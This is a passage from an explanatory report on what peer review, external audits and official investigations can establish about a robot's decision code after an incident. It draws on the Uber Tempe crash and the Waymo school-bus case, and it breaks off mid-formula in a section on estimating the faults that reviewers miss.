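# Peer review and external auditing of a robot's decision code after an incident: what such review can and cannot establish

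## What is a robot's decision code, and who reviews it after an incident?

A robot's decision code is the software that turns what the robot senses into what it does. In a driverless taxi, it uses measurements from cameras, radar and lasers to control steering and braking. Warehouse and care robots have different sensors and motors, but their decision code does the same job. When a robot hurts someone or breaks a safety rule, engineers, and sometimes outsiders, examine this code to find out what went wrong. The developer then changes the code and usually announces that the problem is fixed.

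That announcement combines a claim that the review found a cause of this incident with a prediction that the changed robot will not do it again. The evidence can be strong for the claim but weak for the prediction.

### One decision, from sensor to wheel

In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) describe every intelligent robot as three connected parts: sensors, a decision-making process, and actuators (the motors and other devices that carry out commands). They admit that this is a simplification, and most of what it leaves out is in the decision-making process.

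On 22 September 2025, in Atlanta, a driverless robotaxi run by Waymo approached a stopped school bus from a side street on the bus's right. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reported in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus and drove away along its left side while students were getting off on the right.

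Waymo's code is private, but driving software commonly handles such a scene in stages. It first merges the raw measurements into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and assigns each a class, such as bus, pedestrian or traffic cone. For a school bus, it must also identify the state, such as "red lights flashing". It then predicts what each object will do over the next few seconds, for instance that a child may step into the road. A planner generates candidate paths (wait, creep forward, go round), scores them for collision risk and progress, and selects the best. Finally, a layer of rules checks the selected path and can override it. The car should stay stopped while the red lights flash, however well "go round" scores. This loop runs many times a second, so after the car has correctly stopped, the software must keep selecting "wait".

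Engineers write some of the decision code by hand. Each hand-written rule pairs a condition with an action, and an order of priority determines which rule applies when two conflict. The rules and their order make up the rule set. Other parts are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and is stored as a large collection of numbers that nobody can read as rules. Classification is nearly always learned, because nobody has managed to write down what a school bus looks like from every angle and in every light. Prediction is mostly learned too, planning is often a mixture, and the overriding rules tend to be hand-written. Designs vary a lot, though. Some developers train one network to turn camera images into a driving path, with few rules around it, while a caged factory arm may have no learned component.

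The Atlanta manoeuvre could have started at any of these stages. The stop arm is on the left of a bus, so a car arriving from the right may not have had it in view. The classifier may have recognised the bus and then lost track of the flashing lights. A rule about getting past an obstacle may have taken priority over the rule about school buses, or the school-bus rule may have covered only approaches from ahead and behind. A bystander could not tell these failures apart. NHTSA named no cause when it opened its investigation.

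### Incident, cause, fix and recurrence

An incident here is an event in which the robot caused harm or broke a safety rule. The Atlanta event counts even though NHTSA's opening file records no crash or injury.

To judge the code, a reviewer needs a specification, which is a statement of what the code is supposed to do. The rules for school buses ultimately come from state traffic law, which legislators wrote for human drivers. Someone at the company has to translate that law into requirements that software can satisfy, including how far from the bus the car must stop, whether a central barrier matters, and how long the car must wait after the lights go off. A mistake in that translation produces code that meets its specification but breaks the law, and a reviewer who checks the code only against the specification will approve it.

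Investigators commonly use a counterfactual test of cause, under which one event is a causal factor in another if the second would not have happened without the first. Winfield and colleagues describe an invented case in which this test is hard to apply. Rose, an elderly woman, falls at home, and her assistance robot fails to call for help. The investigators conclude that repeated disinfecting has almost certainly damaged the robot's sensors, and they find that the wireless link between the robot and the home's central hub kept dropping out. Rose had forgotten her alarm bracelet, but it relied on the same hub and would not have worked either.

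The damaged sensors were a fault, but replacing them alone would not have prevented the alarm from failing. According to the investigators' analysis, the alarm would still have failed because the robot depended on the communication link. This is why their first recommendation is a backup communication system.

A fix is the change made after an incident to stop it happening again; US recall law calls it the remedy. It may be a new rule, a retrained network, or a restriction on where the robot operates. Recurrence is a later incident of the same kind, and "the same kind" has two meanings that are easy to slide between:

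- Recurrence by the same cause means that the same fault acts again, possibly with a different result. A fault that makes the software lose track of a bus's stop arm might also make it lose a crossing guard's sign.
- Recurrence of the same outcome means that another car drives past another stopped school bus, for whatever reason.

People standing near the bus care about the outcome, but reading and changing code is much better suited to removing a particular cause. Similar failures can have different causes. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Honda and Acura vehicles after 701 complaints about engines that would not restart after the automatic stop feature had shut them off. NHTSA was already investigating similar failures in Hondas, but it noted that the vehicles in the new case appeared to have different root causes and responded differently to repairs. A driver stranded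 at a junction could not tell which defect the car had, and a repair that fixes one defect might not fix the other.

### Three kinds of review

In peer review, engineers other than the code's author, usually from the same organisation, check whether a change is correct. They look at the altered lines, the author's explanation and the test results, then approve the change or send it back. They normally start from the author's diagnosis of the incident, so if that diagnosis is wrong, they can approve a well-written change to the wrong code.

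In an external audit, people from outside the developer check whether the code, or the process that produced it, meets a stated standard. The audit's scope and the auditors' access are also specified, and auditors differ in how independent they are of the company that hired them. Their conclusions are relative to that standard. For example, auditors of a development process might confirm that every required hazard analysis exists and is signed, without anyone having run the software.

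Official investigators work for a public body and ask why the incident happened. Winfield and colleagues divide accident investigation into three questions: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent similar events. They stress that the purpose is to learn, and that safety-critical industries therefore keep these investigations separate from any attempt to assign blame or liability. In aviation, for instance, investigators' material may be used only for safety purposes.

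Most investigations take place inside companies. According to Winfield and colleagues, airlines and hospitals regularly run hundreds or thousands of their own investigations a year and finish them in days or weeks. National bodies take months or years, but they can trace a cause across several companies and into the regulations, while an in-house team usually looks only within its own organisation. A robot developer's incident team can work quickly and has full access to the code, but the same company diagnoses the problem, writes the fix and reviews it.

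All of these reviews can cover the same incident and reach favourable findings without contradicting each other. A patch can be correct and a development process can conform to its standard even though the cause of the incident lies somewhere that neither the peer reviewers nor the auditors looked.

### Who can do what in the United States

Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and they do not need NHTSA's approval before selling them. The agency's main power is its authority over safety defects. It can demand information from a manufacturer, and it can order a recall if the manufacturer declines to start one. If a vehicle has a safety defect, the manufacturer must notify owners and provide a free remedy, which for a driverless fleet is often a software update.

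NHTSA's public list of cases shows the steps its investigators follow. When someone petitions for an investigation, they first decide whether to grant or deny the request. In a preliminary evaluation, they assess the scope, cause and risk of an alleged defect, and in an engineering analysis, they examine its scope and severity further. An investigation can start from a single media report, as the Atlanta case did on 17 October 2025. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week. Based on that mileage and its contacts with the company, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had already occurred.

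NHTSA opens a recall query to assess whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It opened one on Waymo's school-bus recall on 6 November 2026, also seeking the cause of the incidents reported after the remedy. Recall queries are the closest thing in US practice to an official test of whether a changed robot will repeat a failure, but they tend to come late. In each of three recall queries opened between 23 October and 6 November 2026 (the other two concerned frozen rear-view camera images and battery packs), there had already been reports of failures after the remedy.

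The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is an independent agency that chooses which road crashes to investigate, determines a probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which nobody is required to follow. It cannot order a recall, impose a fine or make a company change its code. Manufacturers commonly take part in its fact-finding, which gives investigators access to company engineers and recorded data. Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports in lawsuits for damages. Its investigations have included crashes of Tesla's partly automated cars and of an Uber test vehicle. An NTSB report is often the best public document for understanding what the decision code did.

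State licensing bodies can act the fastest, though with the least precision, by suspending a company's permits. In California, companies need permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy driverless cars, and a separate state commission authorises them to carry paying passengers. Other states require much less. The department can suspend or revoke its permits, and in October 2023 it suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. A suspension takes the robots off the road at once, whatever the cause of the incident turns out to be. This prevents a recurrence while the suspension lasts, but the state then faces the hard decision of whether to lift it.

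### Duties for other robots in the EU and the UK

Most robots that are not vehicles, toys or medical devices count as machinery in EU law. The Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's compliance guide, *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Much of the regulation concerns what manufacturers must do before sale. The European Parliament's summary of the law, *Regulation on machinery products*, lists safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning among the products that a third party must assess. Lawyers can still argue over whether that phrase covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and then freezes.

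Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. This last duty is important for software because a developer that updates a whole fleet overnight may leave no robot running the version that investigators need to examine.

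However, Article 73 will not apply directly to most of these robots. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into the group of products to which only a few articles of the AI Act apply, and Article 73 is not among them. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. For other products, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk have also been delayed, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 will have little effect until then. Surgical robots are medical devices, so they fall under Article 73 only for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and injuries are reported under the medical-device rules.

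The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for dedicated inspectors to investigate incidents, but only those involving automated road vehicles. The inspectors determine what caused an incident and may not determine blame or liability. They report their findings to the Secretary of State, and a report may include facts from which a reader could infer blame. Inspectors can require anyone to hand over information, enter and search premises (normally with a warrant), operate computers found there to access data, and seize equipment. Anyone who obstructs them faces up to two years in prison.

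A separate regulator is responsible for enforcement. The government's call for evidence, *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, describes how that regulator could suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation, or order a company to ensure its vehicles do not commit a similar infraction again. Such an order concerns recurrence in the outcome sense, so a company could not satisfy it just by showing that it had removed one cause. Little of this is in operation yet. The official copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the section on the inspectors' purpose as "prospective", meaning not yet in force, and PACTS, a transport-safety body, lists the main regulations among the legislation still to come.

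### Why most of the evidence concerns cars

Driverless cars operate on public roads, in front of witnesses and cameras, and the agencies that oversee them make recall filings, investigation files and crash reports public. The record for other robots is sparse. Winfield and colleagues searched the US workplace-safety regulator's accident database, which goes back to 1984, for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal, at a time when more than 2.4 million industrial robots were in use worldwide. A Finnish study they cite covered only 25 severe accidents over 17 years. Winfield and colleagues knew of a shopping-mall security robot that bruised a child's leg only because a national newspaper had reported it.

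Surgical robots are the partial exception. Another study that Winfield and colleagues cite used 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration between 2000 and 2013, including 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, over more than 1.75 million procedures. Those figures give a rough idea of how often something went wrong, but they do not distinguish a fault in the decision code from a broken instrument, and they cannot show whether a particular software fix worked.

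The reliance on cars is a limitation, because methods that work tolerably for robotaxis may be harder to apply to a care robot in someone's flat. A reviewer of driving software can use traffic law as at least the beginnings of a specification, and miles driven as a rough count of the chances a car has had to fail, but a reviewer of a care robot has neither.

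## How do reviewers trace an incident back to the code?

Reviewers trace an incident by working backwards from the harm to the decision that led to it, then to the code that produced that decision. They begin by preserving the exact software the robot was running and recovering its logs. They use the logs to build a timeline of what the robot sensed, how it classified each object, what it predicted and what it chose to do. They then look for the earliest decision they would have wanted the robot to make differently, and test whether a different decision would have avoided the harm.

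One of the most detailed public examples is the investigation of a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crossing. The car was driving itself, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) and a technical attachment, the *Vehicle Automation Report*.

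### Preserving the software and recovering the logs

Developers change driving software often, so reviewers need the version that was running during the incident. Uber's car in Tempe ran version 2018.071.3p1. By September 2018 Uber had a version that handled the same scene quite differently, and a reviewer who examined only the later version would have learned little about the crash.

Reviewers also need the maps and settings. Uber's system drove only on routes the company had mapped, and it used the mapped route as its initial plan. Its settings capped how hard it could brake. When the operator engaged Uber's system, Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not rank competing commands. A reviewer who ran Uber's code with Volvo's systems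 active would have been testing a different configuration from the one involved in the incident.

Uber gave the investigators a summary of its data and, at their request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division also belonged to the three-person group behind the technical attachment, along with an NTSB investigator and a technical adviser from Volvo. The investigators could check Uber's record of the car's movements against data from Volvo's factory-fitted modules, which covered between 8 and 15 seconds around the impact, and the two matched. That check did not cover how Uber's software had classified the pedestrian, so the investigators depended on Uber alone for evidence about the decision code.

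Reviewers can use logs to correct a witness's account. The operator said that just before the crash she had been using a tablet meant for reporting software problems. The tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone for the whole trip. But recordings can mislead reviewers. In the dashcam video, the pedestrian emerges from darkness about two seconds before impact, which makes it seem that no driver could have seen her earlier. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video.

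### The last 5.6 seconds

The table follows the timeline the NTSB reconstructed. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when its radar first detected the pedestrian. After that, the classifications came from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (by radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
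| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

She was walking across the road throughout, and the software had her position the whole time. It failed to predict her path because of how it combined a goal with her tracking history. The software assigned the goal according to the object's class, so a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would normally be expected to continue along that lane. The tracking history was the object's earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using that history and treated her as a new object. A single position gives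 no speed or direction, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would move along the left lane, as a vehicle or bicycle would.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it had placed her fully in the car's lane and the steering plan no longer worked. The situation now met Uber's definition of an emergency, in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g) or increasing braking by more than 5 metres per second squared each second.

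In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could also take over, but the software did not alert her. Uber said it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow gradually, as it began to do 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

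### Code that followed its design

Reviewers next look for the first decision that differs from what they wanted, which in Tempe depends on whose standard they apply. Most of the sequence matched Uber's design. The system reported no sensor or software failures on the trip. Uber's engineers had designed it to drop the tracking history of a reclassified object, to treat unknown objects as stationary, to wait one second in an emergency and not to brake hard when that would only make a crash less severe. The NTSB says the failure to brake happened "per design". A colleague who checked these rules against the specification would have approved them all.

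The specification also had a gap. Uber's software did not assign a goal to a pedestrian who was away from a crossing. It could still use such a person's observed speed to predict that they would cross, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one. Arizona law requires pedestrians to give way when they cross away from a crossing, but it also requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting any pedestrian on any road. Uber had prepared its operators for people crossing mid-block, and the operators told investigators that they encountered such people during testing. The fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

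The misclassification is harder to explain. The location cannot be the whole reason. The NTSB says at one point that the software misclassified the pedestrian because its design did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk, but the NTSB's description of that design includes people whom the software had classified as pedestrians away from crossings. Neither document explains what in the sensor data made the classification change from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle, so the trace goes back only as far as the classifier's output.

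### Would a different decision have avoided the crash?

Reviewers now apply the counterfactual test of cause to each step. Winfield and colleagues recommend why-because analysis, in which investigators draw a graph linking each event to the events it depended on and apply the test to every link. The graph also includes things that should have happened but did not, such as braking.

Removing the one-second delay, the most alarming rule in the Tempe timeline, would have changed little by itself. Under Uber's limits, the software needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By simple arithmetic, braking at once within those limits would have slowed the car by about 8 mph, so it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph. To prevent the crash, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake more sharply.

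Volvo simulated what its own emergency braking would have done if it had been active. Across 20 variations of the pedestrian's speed and angle, the simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided some independent support. In its track test, a standard Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it. Uber also re-ran the crash with changed software and reported that the car would have braked in time.

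The NTSB also estimated how long an attentive human operator would have had to stop the car. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when the pedestrian was just entering the left lane. A driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment could have stopped in time. Four nights after the crash, an officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet (194 metres) away. The test showed that the street lighting was good enough, but it was much weaker evidence of when an unprepared driver at 44 mph would have noticed the pedestrian, because the officer was looking for someone.

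### Causes outside the code

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (people's tendency to stop paying attention to a system that rarely fails) as contributing factors, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department. The formal statement of cause does not mention any specific rule in the software.

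The evidence about supervision was as detailed as the evidence about the code. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Uber had a camera pointing at her, but supervisors rarely reviewed operators' footage, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

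An attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, and so would working emergency braking or software that kept the tracking history. All three pass the counterfactual test, so choosing one as the probable cause is a judgement about responsibility and prevention as well as a finding of fact. Beside the crash site, the strip between the carriageways had a decorative brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and the city of Tempe has since replaced it with rocks that are unsuitable for walking on.

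### A flight recorder for other robots

Uber's car recorded a great deal of data, partly because engineers were still developing it, but a care robot or a toy may record almost nothing of use to an investigator. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a standard recorder for robots, modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. They named it the ethical black box because they thought deploying a robot without one would be irresponsible. In UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?*, Winfield restates the proposal, saying that the law should require all robots, and some other AI systems, to keep a continuous, time-stamped log of their internal state, key decisions and samples of their sensor data.

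In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) set out a draft standard for data recorders in robots that interact with people. Data may flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording cannot affect what the robot does. When the storage is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest records. This can destroy evidence if the robot keeps running after an accident, as the care robot did in the invented case of Rose's fall. Winfield and colleagues note that aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, while some car recorders keep only 30 seconds.

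The draft standard makes very little compulsory. Each operational record must contain the robot's clock time and a checksum, a short number calculated from the record to reveal whether it has changed. The checksum is non-cryptographic, so it can catch accidental damage but would not stop someone from altering a record and calculating a new checksum. The robot's decision and the reason for it, its sensor and motor readings, and its version number are all optional, and there is no dedicated field for the version of its decision code. A robot could therefore meet the standard without recording what investigators need for even the first steps of a trace.

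*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) claims that a record of the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision. This is plausible for a rule set if the recorder stores which rule applied and what inputs it received. It is too optimistic for a classifier like the one in Tempe, where investigators had a record of each change in the classification but still could not explain why it changed.

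### Staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a British research project, tested the recorder in mock accident investigations. In July 2022, five volunteers acted out an accident involving Pepper, a care robot with pre-programmed behaviour. Two investigators examined the scene, questioned the witnesses and read the logs, and correctly identified the robot's role. In June 2023, the scenario was a girl's unhealthy attachment to a robotic dog whose behaviour had changed, partly because of a software virus. For ethical and practical reasons, the team staged only the investigation, not the psychological harm. The investigators found the cause of the robot's misbehaviour.

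*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of a staged case. It involves an exoskeleton, a powered frame that a person wears, here to help with lifting. In the story, a warehouse worker called Paul has a scuffle with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then goes back to work alone, against advice, and is lifting a box when the exoskeleton stops responding and the box falls on his face. The organisers produced the failure by disconnecting the power while Paul was not actually moving a box. The two investigators arrived after the performance and knew only what type of robot was involved. They interviewed six people and then examined the recorder's data, 12 values stored once a second: signals from the wearer's muscles, commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature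 of each elbow.

The muscle signals were missing because of a fault on the day. Mike said that Paul had used the exoskeleton to push him, and Paul denied it. The log showed no arm movement at the time of the scuffle, which supported Paul, but without the muscle signals the investigators had little confidence in that conclusion. They were much more confident about the second accident, because every value dropped to zero when Paul fell. The paper calls this "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss. But it also reports that records containing only zeros could mean a fault in the recorder, and recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that the robot is running. The witnesses helped to confirm the power loss, since Paul said the exoskeleton had stopped following his movements and the paramedic in the story found it too stiff to move.

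The investigators found the log hard to interpret and would have liked an exoskeleton expert on the team. They thought they should have read it before the interviews so that they could ask more specific questions, but they also saw a danger in this, because a log can be persuasive even when it records only part of what happened. A log can also miss brief events if its sampling rate is too low. A shove can last less than a second, and in Tempe the classification changed several times in 1.1 seconds, so a recorder that stored one reading a second would have missed most of those changes.

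The Responsible Technology Institute's *Successful accident investigation for RoboTIPS project* concludes that the investigators worked out what happened "with reasonable accuracy". This is encouraging but weak evidence. The lead investigator had helped write the framework being tested, and one of the paper's authors played the manufacturer's representative. No second team investigated the same accident without the recorder, so we don't know how much the log improved the result. The planted fault, a loss of power, was also much easier to recognise in a log than a badly ordered rule would be.

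### Other routes to the same harm

A successful trace identifies a chain of events sufficient to cause the harm. In Tempe, the software lost the pedestrian's tracking history when its classifications changed, and it recognized the danger late. The car did not brake, and the operator was not watching. Other chains may also lead to the same harm. If Uber had fixed only the loss of tracking history, a pedestrian who stepped out from behind a parked van one second before impact would still have had no history to keep, and the software would still have held back the brakes.

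A trace also covers only what the robot recorded on one occasion. Uber's cars may have dropped a pedestrian's tracking history on many earlier drives without hurting anyone, because the person stopped or an operator took over. To find out how common that was, reviewers would have to search the logs of drives on which nothing seemed to go wrong.

Investigators also have the benefit of hindsight, because they know from the start which object mattered, while the software had to deal with everything around the car. Even the one-second delay had a reason, and the NTSB accepted that briefly holding back a planned manoeuvre may be reasonable in a system still under development. Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car, and in none had a test car hit a pedestrian. An engineer reading that list in February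 2018 would have had little reason to examine the rule about tracking history first.

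## How many faults do reviewers find by reading code?

In studies, reviewers of code or designs have found between about half and four fifths of the faults eventually discovered. Those figures come from careful reviews, some of quite small programs. Engineers who examine a robot's decision code after an incident may have far more to read.

A review's yield is the share of the code's faults that it finds. To calculate it, researchers need the total number of faults, which nobody knows. They can wait to see which faults turn up later, or give reviewers a program whose faults the researchers already know. Both methods can miss faults that never become apparent, so the true yield may be lower than the published one.

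### Formal inspections

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a strict way of reading code that IBM had been using. About four people study the code separately and then meet. They include the programmer who wrote it, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. One of them, usually the programmer, paraphrases the code aloud, covering every branch at least once. When someone spots an error, the moderator records it and the team moves on without discussing how to repair it. The programmer makes the repairs afterwards and the moderator checks them. If the repairs change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

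In Fagan's best result, inspections found 82% of the known errors in a business program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote at Aetna, an insurance company. Inspections of the design and the code found 38 errors per thousand statements, and later testing found another eight per thousand. Nobody found any more in the acceptance test or in six months of use. In a case from systems programming (the software that runs the computer itself), inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. That total leaves out any errors users found afterwards.

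Fagan was promoting the method he reported on, and he warned that the IBM figures did not represent every situation. People checking their own work seem to do worse. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which uses data from training courses, reports that developers found 53% of the faults they had introduced during design when they reviewed their own designs.

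Six months of trouble-free use is also weaker evidence for a robot than for an insurance program. A fault in a robotaxi may take effect only when a school bus, a side street and a particular angle of approach occur together, which may not happen for years.

These yields depend on what reviewers count as an error. Fagan counts anything that causes a malfunction or prevents the expected or specified result. Uber's one-second braking delay was part of the design, so it would probably not have counted. Inspectors might have done better by examining the design's requirements. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where teams found significantly more defects per page in requirements than in later documents, and the density fell exponentially as the work got closer to code. The comparison is rough because a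 page of requirements describes much more behaviour than a page of code, but it suggests that a review confined to code can miss defects that inspectors would find in the requirements.

### Everyday review

Fagan's meetings take a lot of time, and many companies now use a lighter process. The author submits a change, a tool highlights the altered lines, and colleagues comment when they have time. Bacchelli and Bird studied this process at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). They observed 17 developers at work, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 comments from 200 review discussions.

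Among the programmers, 44% gave finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code, more than gave any other reason. Yet only 78 of the comments (14%) were about defects. Of these, 65 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as an overlooked corner case, and five were about security. Reviewers wrote 165 comments about matters such as readability and unused code, more than twice as many as about defects.

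The 14% is a share of comments, so it cannot be compared with Fagan's 82%. A reviewer could catch every fault in a change and still write mostly about variable names. Bacchelli and Bird did not know how many faults the code contained, and they sampled only discussions with at least two comments. Their findings about how well reviewers understand code are more useful here. Reviewers told them that the hardest part of a review was understanding the reason for the change, and 91% of the programmers said that unfamiliar files took longer to review. Most also said that reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, typically deeper and more likely to expose subtle defects. Bacchelli and Bird conclude that relying on this kind of review for quality assurance "may be fraught".

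This matters after an incident because the fix may be only a few lines long. A reviewer who reads only those lines can confirm that the car now waits when a school bus's red lights flash. But the reviewer has to read unchanged code to learn whether some other rule can still send the car forward.

Many open-source projects require code review and still find large numbers of vulnerabilities after release, as Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) note in their study of the Chromium OS project. The study compared reviews that caught security defects with reviews that let them through.

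### Seven known faults and thirty reviewers

Researchers who know the faults in advance can measure individual reviewers more directly. In one experiment, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. The vulnerabilities, of three familiar types, let an attacker run a hostile script in another user's browser, trick that browser into sending an unwanted request, or insert commands into a database query.

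None of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. More experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, so a company cannot assume that its most senior engineer will catch what others miss. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Reviewers may therefore differ partly in how readily they report a suspected vulnerability, and a team that mocks false alarms could end up finding fewer real ones.

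The task was in some ways easier than reviewing a robot's decision code. The program was small, and web developers have published lists of these vulnerabilities. Nobody has a comparable list of all the street scenes that a driving rule might fail to cover.

### A million lines at 200 lines an hour

Industry guidelines commonly recommend reading about 200 lines of code an hour. At that rate, one person needs 5,000 hours to read a million lines. Fagan found that most teams detect fewer errors after two hours and recommended no more than two two-hour sessions a day. At four hours a day, reading a million lines takes 1,250 working days, or about five years.

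Team inspection takes far more labor. The University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, a lecture slide, estimates up to 40 person-hours for 500 statements and about 40 person-years for a million lines. A developer that changes its driving software every few weeks cannot inspect all of it this way between releases.

The recommended rate is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is mixed. For systems programming, Fagan suggested 125 lines an hour when preparing to inspect code and 150 in the meeting, but he expected ordinary business programs to be quicker to inspect. The Aetna team prepared at 709 statements an hour and inspected code at 539, and its combined inspections still had the 82% yield. A later analysis of NASA's inspections supported inspecting more pages an hour than the agency had been recommending.

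Other figures suggest that reviewers find more defects when they read more slowly. In a blog post, Conley quotes a study in which reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour were better than average at finding defects. When reviewers read more than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Batch size seems to matter too. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* reports that the number of defects found per line dropped sharply when reviewers had more than 200 lines to review. The study behind that article came from a company that sells review tools, and Conley appears to be quoting the same study.

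Those figures count the defects that reviewers found per line, but not the defects they missed. Reviewers may read faulty code more slowly because they keep stopping to write up the faults, which could explain some of the apparent benefit of slow reading. A fair test would give reviewers the same faulty code and assign them different reading speeds.

A clean result from a hurried review is weak evidence that the code has no other faults. NASA's software handbook says that an inspection done with very little effort, or without individual preparation, is very unlikely to have found most of the defects. If a robot developer announces that its engineers reviewed the code and found nothing else wrong, it is useful to ask how many lines they read and how long they took.

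### Estimating what both reviewers missed

A team can use its own record to estimate how many faults remain. In Fagan's example, a team that usually finds half the errors in its inspections finds ten in a module, so it can expect another ten. A team without a record can have two people review the same code separately and compare their lists.

Suppose Ana finds 12 faults and Ben finds 10, and six faults appear on both lists. Ben found six of Ana's 12, which suggests that he finds about half of all the faults. If his 10 are half the total, the total is 20:

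estimated total = (Ana's faults × Ben's faults) / faults in common = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

If one reviewer finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 found by both, they have found 16 different faults. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so an estimated four remain unseen. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch.

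With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap changes the estimate a lot. If Ana and Ben had five faults in common, the estimated total would be 24 and seven would remain unfound. With seven in common, the total would be about 17 and two would remain. Before making the estimate, someone also has to remove the false alarms and decide when two differently worded reports describe the same fault.

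The method assumes that Ben is as likely to find a fault that Ana missed as one that she found. This assumption is usually false, because some faults are harder for everybody to find than others. Suppose the code also contains ten faults that neither Ana nor Ben would recognise. Their lists do not change, so the estimate is still 20 faults with four unseen, but the code has 30 faults with 14 unseen.

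The bias does not require faults that are impossible to find. Let p be Ana's chance of finding a particular fault and q be Ben's. With many faults, the estimate comes out at roughly the true total multiplied by

(average p × average q) / average of (p × q)

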